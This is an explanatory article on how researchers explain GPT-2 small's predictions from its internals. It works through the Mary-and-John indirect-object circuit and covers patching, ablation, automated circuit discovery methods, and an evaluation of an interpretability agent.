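# Explaining GPT-2's predictions from its internal workings: methods, evidence and limits

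## What GPT-2 computes and what an explanation of it must explain

GPT-2 is a language model: a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. OpenAI released it in 2019 in four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has become the standard test case for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. The plain name GPT-2 will mean this small version from here on. It has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (Older texts give 117 million, the figure that Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, published when they introduced the model. OpenAI later put it down to a counting error.)

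Anyone can download all 124 million of GPT-2's parameters and recompute any prediction exactly, but the parameters don't come with an explanation of why the model makes that prediction. Engineers wrote the training procedure that produced them, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 gives " Mary" a much higher probability than " John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and later work still extends or disputes their answer. To understand any such answer, one first has to know what GPT-2 does with the prompt, step by step.

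### From the prompt to a probability

A fixed procedure called byte-pair encoding first splits the text into tokens from a list of 50,257. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. A word's token includes the space before it, so the answer is " Mary" and not "Mary". The example prompt becomes 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

GPT-2 then looks up each token in a learned table (the embedding) to get a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. " John" is at positions 4 and 10. At this stage, its two occurrences have the same token vector but different position vectors, and nothing in either sum indicates that the token also appears elsewhere.

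The 14 vectors now pass through 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads and MLPs compute something from the vectors and add the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

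An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Its work splits into two halves with separate weights. Consider one head at the last token, " to". The query-key half settles where the information comes from. It turns the vector at " to" into a query of 64 numbers and the vector at each position into a key of the same length. The dot product of the query with each key gives one score per position, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The output-value half settles what gets copied: it passes the vector at each position through a second pair of learned matrices, and the head adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights. For position i the head's output is

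output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j)

where x(j) is the vector at position j as the head receives it, A(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j, and W_OV is the product of the two output-value matrices. Elhage and colleagues draw attention to a useful consequence. If one records A on a prompt and holds it fixed, the rest of the head is a linear map, which is about as simple as mathematics gets. A researcher can therefore ask why a head attends to " Mary" separately from what the head does with " Mary" once it attends there.

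Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and only attention heads move information between positions. These two facts constrain any explanation of the example. The vector at " Mary", position 2, cannot reflect the two Johns that come after it, and no vector before position 10 can encode that " John" has occurred twice. The prediction comes from the vector at " to", position 14, alone. A head, or a series of heads, must therefore bring the name " Mary" forward to that position, and if the repetition of " John" matters to the answer, heads must carry that information forward as well.

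The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's 768-number vector by a matrix to get the inputs of 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by another matrix to produce 768 numbers again. Researchers have made less progress explaining MLPs than attention. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness, and Wang and colleagues included only attention heads in their circuit.

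After layer 11, GPT-2 rescales the final vector at " to" (layer normalisation) and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens. Softmax converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name across 100,000 prompts like the Mary-and-John one, so the right name is typically about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one. Its average probability was 49%, with the rest spread over the other tokens.

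GPT-2's own computation ends with the probabilities. A separate sampling step picks the word that appears on the screen. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, lets users change the sampling settings and see how the choice of word changes.

### Why it matters that the parts add up

Write xₗ for the residual stream as it enters layer l, hₗⱼ for the output of head j in that layer, and mₗ for the MLP. Wang and colleagues set out the update for the full model, and in two steps it reads

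yₗ = xₗ + Σⱼ hₗⱼ(xₗ)

xₗ₊₁ = yₗ + mₗ(yₗ)

The heads of a layer all start from the same xₗ and work in parallel; the MLP starts from the stream with their outputs already in it. Chaining the 12 layers together gives

x₁₂ = x₀ + (the outputs of all 144 heads) + (the outputs of all 12 MLPs)

Leaving aside some constants, the final vector is thus exactly the sum of 157 terms. Let d be the learned vector for " Mary" minus the learned vector for " John". The logit difference is the dot product of d with the normalised final vector, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. We can therefore calculate how much each term, such as the embedding, head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) or the MLP of layer 3, added to the lead of " Mary" over " John". Many other kinds of network cannot be broken down this way, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output and leaves no separate contributions.

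The list of 157 contributions does not amount to an explanation, partly because layer normalisation divides the final vector by a measure of its spread. That measure depends on all 157 terms at once, so each contribution is well defined only if the divisor is held fixed. Wang and colleagues faced this problem and used unscaled dot products, after finding that more elaborate corrections gave similar results.

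The other complication is that the ledger records only what each part wrote directly towards the answer. A head in an early layer may write nothing that favours " Mary", so its entry would be close to zero, and still be indispensable because a later head uses its output to attend to the right place. To find such parts, a researcher has to replace a part's output (patching) or remove it (ablation) and measure how the scores change.

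Inspecting the residual stream itself doesn't help much either. The 12 MLPs have 36,864 neurons in total, which share a channel 768 numbers wide with the attention heads. Elhage and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. They also note that rotating the whole space, and adjusting the matrices to match, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single number in a vector to mean something on its own. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space, which they call features.

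### Three things people mean by a "learned pattern"

Saying that GPT-2 has learned a pattern is an ambiguous answer to the question about " Mary", as a simpler case shows. In English text, "Barack" is often followed by "Obama". This is a regularity in the training text, and one could establish it by counting words without examining the model.

A transformer can also hold this regularity in its weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that every model of this type has a direct path from the embedding to the output that skips all the layers. Multiplying the matrices at the two ends of this path gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. The table often seems to help represent pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which no general rule of grammar would predict. Each entry is a structure in the weights, so it is present whatever text the model is processing, including a sentence about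 Mary and John.

GPT-2 uses the same weights on every prompt but computes new activations for each one. When a prompt contains " Barack", the vector at that position points partly in a direction that raises the score of " Obama". This does not happen on the Mary prompt.

The three can differ, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Radford and colleagues reported that all four sizes of GPT-2 still underfit their training text, which means the text held regularities that the weights had not captured. Weights can also produce patterns that are absent from the text. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which nobody writes. This happens because the head handles where to attend and what to copy separately,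 so a study of the training text alone would never have revealed it.

An activation vector may contain information that the model does not use, so a correlation between an activation and a property is not enough to show that the activation represents the property. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt a three-part test from earlier philosophical work. Under this test, an activation represents a property if it correlates with the property, removing that information harms the model's performance, and inserting the information where it does not belong causes the model to make the corresponding mistake.

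The term "learned pattern" is clearest when it refers only to a regularity in the training text that the trained weights use, with "component" or "activation" used for the part of the model that carries it.

### What, how, and how it came about

"Why did GPT-2 predict Mary?" can be a request for any of three things.

Someone asking for an explanation may want to know what the model does in general, such as whether it reliably completes such sentences with the name that occurred once. Running the model can answer this, but the answer depends on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The weights have not changed since 2019, so the gap has to come from the choice of prompts or the rule for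 counting a success. Specifying a behaviour well therefore requires stating both.

The question may instead be how the trained model makes its prediction. Outputs can rule out some answers but can't settle the question here. If GPT-2 simply repeated the first name in the sentence, it would get the example right but fail when the sentence began "When John and Mary", so a test with the names swapped can rule this method out. Other methods are harder to tell apart. To avoid repeating " John", the model could track either the word itself or the position where it first appeared. Both methods give the same answer on ordinary prompts of this form, so finding out which one the model uses requires intervening inside the network.

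Finally, somebody may want to know how GPT-2 came to work this way. Answering that requires a history of its training, including the text OpenAI used, the objective of predicting each token from the ones before it, and the order in which abilities appeared. How much this history can explain about a single prediction is disputed, but it is a different subject from how GPT-2 computes that prediction. The explanation "because training rewarded correct predictions" would be as true of a network that picked out " Mary" through an entirely different computation as it is of GPT-2.

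Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. GPT-2's implementation is fully known, since every multiplication is on record, and the goal is easy to state for a chosen task. The algorithm is still missing, and a full record of the multiplications does not reveal it. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about their one-layer models, which they had reduced to lookup tables. A single table has about 2.5 billion entries. They wrote that no algorithmic mystery remained, but that there was far too much for a person to hold in mind.

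### What a mechanistic account has to contain

Philosophers of science studied this kind of explanation well before anyone applied it to language models. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) examined how biologists explain things and defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In their example of a nerve signal crossing a synapse, the entities are neurons, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most cited characterisations and adds that philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided setting strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

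Under this definition, an explanation must say what the parts do as well as list them. Machamer and colleagues remark that what penicillin does cures pneumonia, not the penicillin itself. They also require continuity, so if a mechanism runs from A to B to C, an explanation has a gap wherever it cannot say how one stage leads to the next. The mechanism must also work in the same way always or for the most part, so an explanation that fits only one prompt would not qualify.

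Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and left other fields open. Later work extended their account to neural networks, including *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), which treats a network as a system of many mechanisms by analogy with the brain. The account fits GPT-2 fairly easily. The starting condition is the prompt and the finishing condition is the set of scores. The entities are heads, MLPs or features, and the activities are attending, copying, and raising or lowering a score. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subset of the model's components and connections responsible for a behaviour.

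A mechanistic account of the prediction " Mary" therefore has to identify the parts involved, describe what each one does and how they connect, and give evidence that together they produce the output. An account can easily get most of this right and still get a connection wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the Mary circuit written by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The description names the main groups of heads correctly, but it describes one group, in the middle layers, as suppressing the score of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had found that this group acts on later heads, steering their attention away from the repeated name. Someone who relied on GPT-5's description would make a false prediction about what happens when the later heads are missing.

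Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability. An explanation qualifies if it concerns the model itself and not surrounding software such as the sampling code, refers to things that exist in the network, traces causes step by step without gaps, and could be proved wrong by evidence. They also separate two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model, and the stronger one also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. This distinction matters because most of the numerical scores in the literature on GPT-2 measure the weaker kind of agreement.

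The stronger standard assumes that a trained network contains one correct explanation to match, but the evidence on whether GPT-2 does is mixed. The standard also requires deciding how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that a network can only be interpreted at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a guarantee about the model's behaviour needs a closer match than someone who is curious how it handles names.

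### Why GPT-2, in 2026

GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards. When Radford and colleagues tested it on predicting the last word of a passage, it was right 46% of the time. Researchers still study it, for practical reasons.

GPT-2's weights are public and, unlike those of a commercial service, do not change from month to month. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, where most people get the model, showed about 10 million downloads in one month in mid-2026. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and refute. Both are hard to do with a model that only its owner can access.

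GPT-2 is small enough that a researcher can switch off each of its 144 attention heads in turn, or each of the 10,296 pairs, and measure the effect over hundreds of prompts. Testing every combination is not feasible because there are more than 10^43 of them, so some searches have to take shortcuts. GPT-2's design is also close enough to that of later models that the lessons may carry over, which is one reason Cho and colleagues give for choosing it as a teaching example.

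Another reason to study GPT-2 is the work already done on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task partly because its findings could be compared with earlier work on the same circuit. Wang and colleagues compare the model to laboratory organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals facts that hold for others. The comparison is fair as long as researchers check whether findings from GPT-2 hold in other models.

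GPT-2 is a poor choice for answering one of the three questions because OpenAI never released its training set, WebText. The set contains about 8 million documents, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. Although researchers can examine every weight in GPT-2, they cannot count how often its training text contained a sentence like the one about Mary and John.

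## Stating the behaviour and finding the parts responsible

GPT-2 might predict " Mary" in the running example because of something about the word "store", and a single prompt cannot rule that out. Researchers therefore use a set of prompts that share one pattern and vary in other ways. They also choose which answers to compare, how to score the comparison, and which contrasting prompts to take replacement activations from. These choices can affect both the circuit they find and the scores they report.

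### Fixing the task

Wang and colleagues named their task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of Mary, who receives the drink. They wrote 15 sentence templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and filled them from lists of 100 English first names and 20 common words. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped. Every name, place and object is a single token, so all prompts from one template have the same length and the same kind of word at each position.

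The candidate answers are the two names in the prompt, and the main score is the difference between their logits. This score excludes all other words, which together get about half of the probability. An explanation based on it covers how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

Different scoring rules help to explain the gap between the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported and the 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 audit. The audit had GPT-2 write three tokens, always taking the most probable one, and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. " Mary" therefore had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. A continuation such as "gave a drink to the waiter" fails under this rule, but Wang and colleagues would count the same prompt as a success so long as " Mary" was more probable than "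 John".

The prompts differed too. The audit used 300 prompts, built from 4 templates, 29 names and 8 objects, and 42 of the 61 failures were on prompts about one object, "the keys". Without the 45 prompts about keys, accuracy would have been about 93%. With fresh prompts drawn from the same lists, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. The audit describes its result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but their 99.3% was calculated with the other scoring rule. The audit gives no name-against-name score for its own prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule and how much from the prompts.

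Other studies have changed the prompts again. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses 12 templates, 149 names, 16 places and 16 objects. Such changes can affect the circuit as well as the score, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found in larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts in the order Mary, John, John scored 0.87 on that order and 0.54 when the first two names were swapped. A circuit found on the swapped order did about equally well on both. GPT-2 may not behave the same way, but the result is a good reason to treat a circuit for indirect objects as specific to the prompts used to find it.

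### Choosing a score

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the common scores in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and trust the logit difference most, because the outputs of a transformer's parts are added together. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 raises the logit difference by 1, whatever the other parts do.

Probability doesn't work like this, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The same contribution can therefore look trivial or decisive. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when a contribution changes the ranking, and that contribution then gets all the credit. The log probability of the right name is smoother, but it flattens out once that name is much more likely than the alternatives, and it can't distinguish a head that raises the logit for " Mary" from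 one that raises the logits for both names.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise either when " Mary" gains or when " John" loses. If GPT-2 strongly prefers " John" on the original prompt, almost any damage to the model will narrow the gap between the two logits and look like progress towards " Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several scores, which takes little effort.

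Some researchers instead compare the whole output using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. It reflects changes in the probability of any of the 50,257 tokens, including many changes unrelated to the names.

### Contrast prompts

A contrast prompt matches the original prompt except for the information under study. Heimersheim and Nanda list several contrast prompts for this task. The table below shows them adapted to the running example, with only the names given.

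| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | Mary | |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | The names, but not the structure |
| Mary and John … Alice | none | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | The names and whether any occurs twice |

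An experiment can only detect parts that respond to something that differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that some name has occurred twice, regardless of which one, would behave the same way on "Mary and John … Mary" as on the original, so an experiment with that pair would miss it. Only the prompts in the last two rows would reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences for exploring, because these show what a given part responds to, and large differences for checking that a proposed circuit is complete.

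Well-chosen contrast prompts can also help show whether GPT-2 avoids " John" by tracking the word or its position. Wang and colleagues built some that change the repeated name but keep its position, and others that do the reverse, to measure the two kinds of information separately.

### Removing a part

The crudest experiment is zero ablation, which sets a part's output to zero to test whether GPT-2 can still do the task. But zero is an arbitrary value. A head may write roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later parts may rely on that constant. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with any information about names, so the score may collapse only because the constant is missing. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and used averages instead.

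Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays the same, so it measures how much the part contributes beyond that average. The result therefore depends heavily on the set. Using the task's own prompts can hide a part's contribution, because a name occurs twice in every one of them. A head that signals the repetition would give a similar output each time, so its average would still contain the signal.

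For this reason, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is intact, so position 10 still holds the subject of the main clause, but no name occurs twice and no single answer stands out. They also computed a separate average for each template. Position 10 holds a name in the running example but a comma in "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". Averaging over both would blur grammatical information that the experiment should preserve.

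Averages can also mislead because the average of a hundred vectors for a hundred names need not resemble any of them, so later parts may receive an input unlike anything they normally process. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this worry about both zeros and averages and prefer resample ablation, which uses the part's actual output on another prompt. This replacement is a vector the part really produces, but it carries information from the other prompt. If Mary gives the drink in that prompt, the replacement removes the original evidence for " Mary" and also adds evidence for " John". The choice of method affects both which parts seem to matter and how good the finished circuit looks.

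### One patch, worked through

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* treats as the main causal technique in the field. A researcher runs GPT-2 on one prompt and saves an activation. The researcher then runs it on a second prompt, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the later layers recompute. The change in the output shows how much the difference between the two activations matters.

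Here is an example with invented numbers. The original prompt is the usual one, and the contrast prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The patch replaces one head's output at the last token of the original run with that head's output at the last token of the contrast run.

| Run | Logit of " Mary" | Logit of " John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
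| Contrast | 12.5 | 16.0 | −3.5 |
| Original with the head patched | 15.2 | 13.7 | 1.5 |

The patch lowers the logit difference by 2.0, which is about 29% of the 7.0 gap between the two unpatched runs. The odds in favour of " Mary" over " John" drop from 33 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. GPT-2 still ranks " Mary" higher, so accuracy would have shown no effect. The " Mary" logit falls by 0.8 and the " John" logit rises by 1.2, so more than half of the change comes from the " John" logit.

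Now suppose the replacement comes from a three-name prompt and the difference falls only to 2.5. The two results don't conflict, because they use different comparisons. The head's output raises the difference in favour of " Mary" by 1.0 compared with an output that carries no information about the answer, and by 2.0 compared with one that carries the opposite information. A reported effect size therefore means little without the contrast prompt used to measure it.

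Inserting a contrast activation into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original activation is necessary. Denoising inserts the original activation into the contrast run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If effects added up, denoising the head in the example would raise the difference from −3.5 to −1.5. That would leave " John" ahead, so this head alone would not be sufficient.

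Noising and denoising can identify different heads. For example, two heads might feed a third. If the third head needs both inputs, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both heads. Restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back, so denoising finds neither. If either input is enough on its own, denoising finds both heads and noising finds neither.

GPT-2 contains something close to the case where one input is enough to produce the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that mainly write the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. From that experiment alone, one would wrongly conclude that the three heads hardly mattered.

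Denoising can also make a late part look more informative than it is. The output of a head in layer 9 already depends on the layers before it, so restoring it may restore the behaviour without showing which earlier parts contributed. In the extreme case, restoring the final vector at " to" restores the prediction completely without identifying any of the parts that produced it.

### Following one route at a time

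After an ordinary patch, every later layer recomputes, so the measured effect combines all the routes by which the patched head can influence the answer. The head in the invented example might write in favour of " Mary" itself. It might instead cause a later head to attend to " Mary", and the later head might do the writing. Path patching separates these possibilities by restricting the patch to chosen routes. In the version that Wang and colleagues designed, it works roughly as follows:

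1. Run GPT-2 on the original and the contrast prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original again with every head held at its original output, except the head under study (the sender), which gets its output from the contrast run. The MLPs recompute.
3. Record how this changes the input of a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final vector that produces the logits.
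4. Run the original once more with the recorded change inserted at the receiver and nowhere else, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

Suppose the ordinary patch lowers the difference by 2.0, but sending the patch straight to the final vector lowers it by only 0.3. If the effects add, the other 1.7 must pass through later heads, and the next step would be to test those heads as receivers. Wang and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 in this way, starting at the logits, finding the heads that affect them directly, then looking for the heads that affect those heads. At each step they used three-name contrasts and averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs.

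In this method, a "direct" route from one head to another includes any MLPs in between, because the MLPs recompute in step 2. An experiment of this kind can't show whether those MLPs did something essential. Holding the other heads fixed also hides the ways in which similar heads influence each other, so Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching where such interactions mattered.

### Automated search

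Tracing a circuit by hand takes many rounds of such experiments. Conmy and colleagues divided the usual process into three steps: choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score; choose the units of analysis, such as whole heads or single neurons; and patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. They automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

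ACDC represents GPT-2 as a graph of about 32,000 connections. There are so many because each part reads the sum of everything written before it, and a head has separate query, key and value inputs. Starting at the output and moving backwards, the algorithm takes one connection at a time and replaces what it carries with the value from a contrast prompt. If G is the full model, H the circuit so far and H′ the circuit without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection permanently when

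KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that usually matches the model less well.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It did less well on the indirect-object task. When the score was the logit difference, it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely, as expected of a search that keeps whatever improves the score. When the score was the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. Results also varied with the contrast prompts, and in one case with the order in which the algorithm visited the connections.

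The order in which ACDC tests components can matter because deletions are permanent. If two heads can each do a job alone, ACDC can delete the first with almost no effect on the model's output, and the second then becomes necessary. The finished circuit includes only the second head, and a reader can't tell from it that the first exists.

Testing connections individually is also slow. *Edge attribution patching*, the method of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes. If a connection carries the activation a, then

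change in score ≈ (a_contrast − a_original) · ∂(score)/∂a

The method uses GPT-2's activations on the two prompts and the gradients from one backward pass. It then ranks the connections by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top k. It doesn't work with the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the contrast value, which is often false. For example, a head that puts 99% of its attention on " Mary" barely responds to a small change in its query, so its gradient is close to zero, but replacing the query entirely might shift its attention elsewhere. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradient form of the method, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the contrast and the original. It also works with the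 KL divergence, because most of those points lie away from the minimum. EAP-IG is still an approximation, and Khadka (2026) notes in *MechRL* that, according to EAP-IG's designers, its scores correlate only weakly with the true effects of removing connections.

Both ACDC and the gradient methods assess each connection separately and need contrast prompts. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, tried to avoid both features. Their method mixes noise into every part at once:

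ĥᵢ = λᵢhᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)εᵢ

Here hᵢ is the output of part i, εᵢ is random noise with the same mean and variance as that output, and λᵢ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the noisy model's predictions towards GPT-2's own and penalises the amount of information that gets through. Parts that matter end up with a λ close to 1, and the researcher decides how many of them to keep.

IBCircuit did better than ACDC at recovering the published indirect-object heads and worse at recovering those for the later-year task. Bian and colleagues suggest that the second task is harder for IBCircuit because many years are correct. They still used contrast prompts to evaluate the circuits. The search may also need contrast prompts, because if the noise takes its mean from the task's own prompts, it should preserve whatever is constant across them, including the fact that a name occurs twice. Wang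 and colleagues chose three-name prompts to avoid this problem.

Every method so far starts from scratch on each new behaviour. MechRL instead trains one policy, a small network that learns by trial and error, to prune GPT-2's graph for any behaviour. The policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections at once, cut all the connections leaving one part, or stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls steeply if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka defines faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to that of an empty circuit, so a perfect match scores 1.

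Khadka trained the policy on twelve GPT-2 behaviours, which were four variants of each of three tasks: the indirect-object task, the later-year task, and completing documentation in Python code. He then tested it on seven new behaviours, after a short extra round of training on each, and its circuits reached a faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. The table gives some of his comparisons, with the number of connections in each circuit and, in brackets, the number of times the method ran GPT-2. The target was a faithfulness of 0.9.

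| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG (logit difference) | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Later year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | missed target | 290 (2,446) |
| Capital of a country | missed target | missed target | 650 (2,364), at 0.89 |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. The gap on the indirect-object task partly reflects quality, since MechRL's circuit scored 0.96 and ACDC's 0.90. MechRL's bracketed figures also leave out about 600,000 runs for the original training and about 40,000 for each round of extra training. Khadka found that a search procedure learned on some behaviours can carry over to others, but does not claim that it takes fewer runs overall.

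EAP-IG narrows the 32,000 connections to 3,000 before the policy starts searching, so it is unclear how much the policy contributes. Khadka checked whether the policy merely keeps the highest-ranked of these. Between 30% and 50% of the connections in its circuits came from below the cut-off that a simple ranking would have used, and deleting them usually lowered faithfulness. The policy therefore does more than follow the ranking, but it can't recover a connection that EAP-IG has thrown out. Khadka had to leave out one well-known behaviour, the continuation of repeated sequences, because its faithful circuit in GPT-2 needed a pool of around 16,000 connections.

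People still choose the prompts, the score, the units of analysis and the acceptable loss of accuracy. In most cases they also choose the contrast prompts, and that choice can determine what the search can find. All four methods return a list of parts or connections with no description of what any of them does, so a graph of 1,123 connections does not give an explanation that a person could follow.

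### When an AI agent already knows the answer

Researchers have also begun to use language models to interpret circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses, three of them of GPT-2 small. The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the parts involved, so it didn't have to find the circuit, only work out what each part does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, write new prompts and revise its hypotheses, and it made about 14 tool calls per part.

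Its explanations often agreed with those of the human experts, as judged by GPT-5. But a simpler system did about as well by giving Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asking for an interpretation in a single step.

The team then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the heads by layer and number, with their published roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so this recall would have been easy to miss. For some other circuits, Claude showed no direct recall but could still guess a plausible account from the task alone.

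Claude does not seem to have relied on recall alone. The team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions and ran both systems again. Performance fell sharply when the shuffled share rose above 70%, which would not happen if Claude had only been reciting. Performance barely changed at lower levels of noise, possibly because Claude was drawing on memory or because it could still make out the pattern in the results. A good score on this circuit is therefore weak evidence that an agent could explain an unpublished one.

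The published answers are also an imperfect standard. Earlier work on Pythia-160M, another small language model, had described head 2.6 as attending to the previous token. When the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published label would lose marks, perhaps unfairly.

The team proposed an alternative test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change GPT-2's predictions very little, so the exchange can be used to check whether the heads an agent groups together are interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping for the indirect-object task scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's averaged 0.03. The test doesn't remove the problem of memory, because an agent that remembered the experts' grouping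 would still score well. It also checks only whether the heads belong together, so a correct grouping with a wrong description would pass.

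## A worked example: how GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits until they reached heads that read little more than the words themselves. Their circuit has 26 heads. Eight are backups that matter mainly when other heads are missing. In the running example about Mary and John, the other 18 act at three positions, which are " went" (5), the second " John" (10) and " to" (14), where GPT-2 makes its prediction. They read mostly from " Mary" (2), the first " John" (4), and positions 5 and 10.

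### The heads that write the answer

The search began with path patching from each head directly to the logits at position 14. Only a few heads in the last three layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally shift the prediction towards the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally shift it away, since patching either one raised the logit difference.

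Wang and colleagues looked at where heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend and what they write. On average, the heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. The more attention a head put on either name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). This suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the three heads' weights copy names. They took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's output-value matrix as if the head had given that position all its attention, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

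These heads would therefore copy " John" as readily as " Mary", so whatever makes GPT-2 choose " Mary" must affect where they attend.

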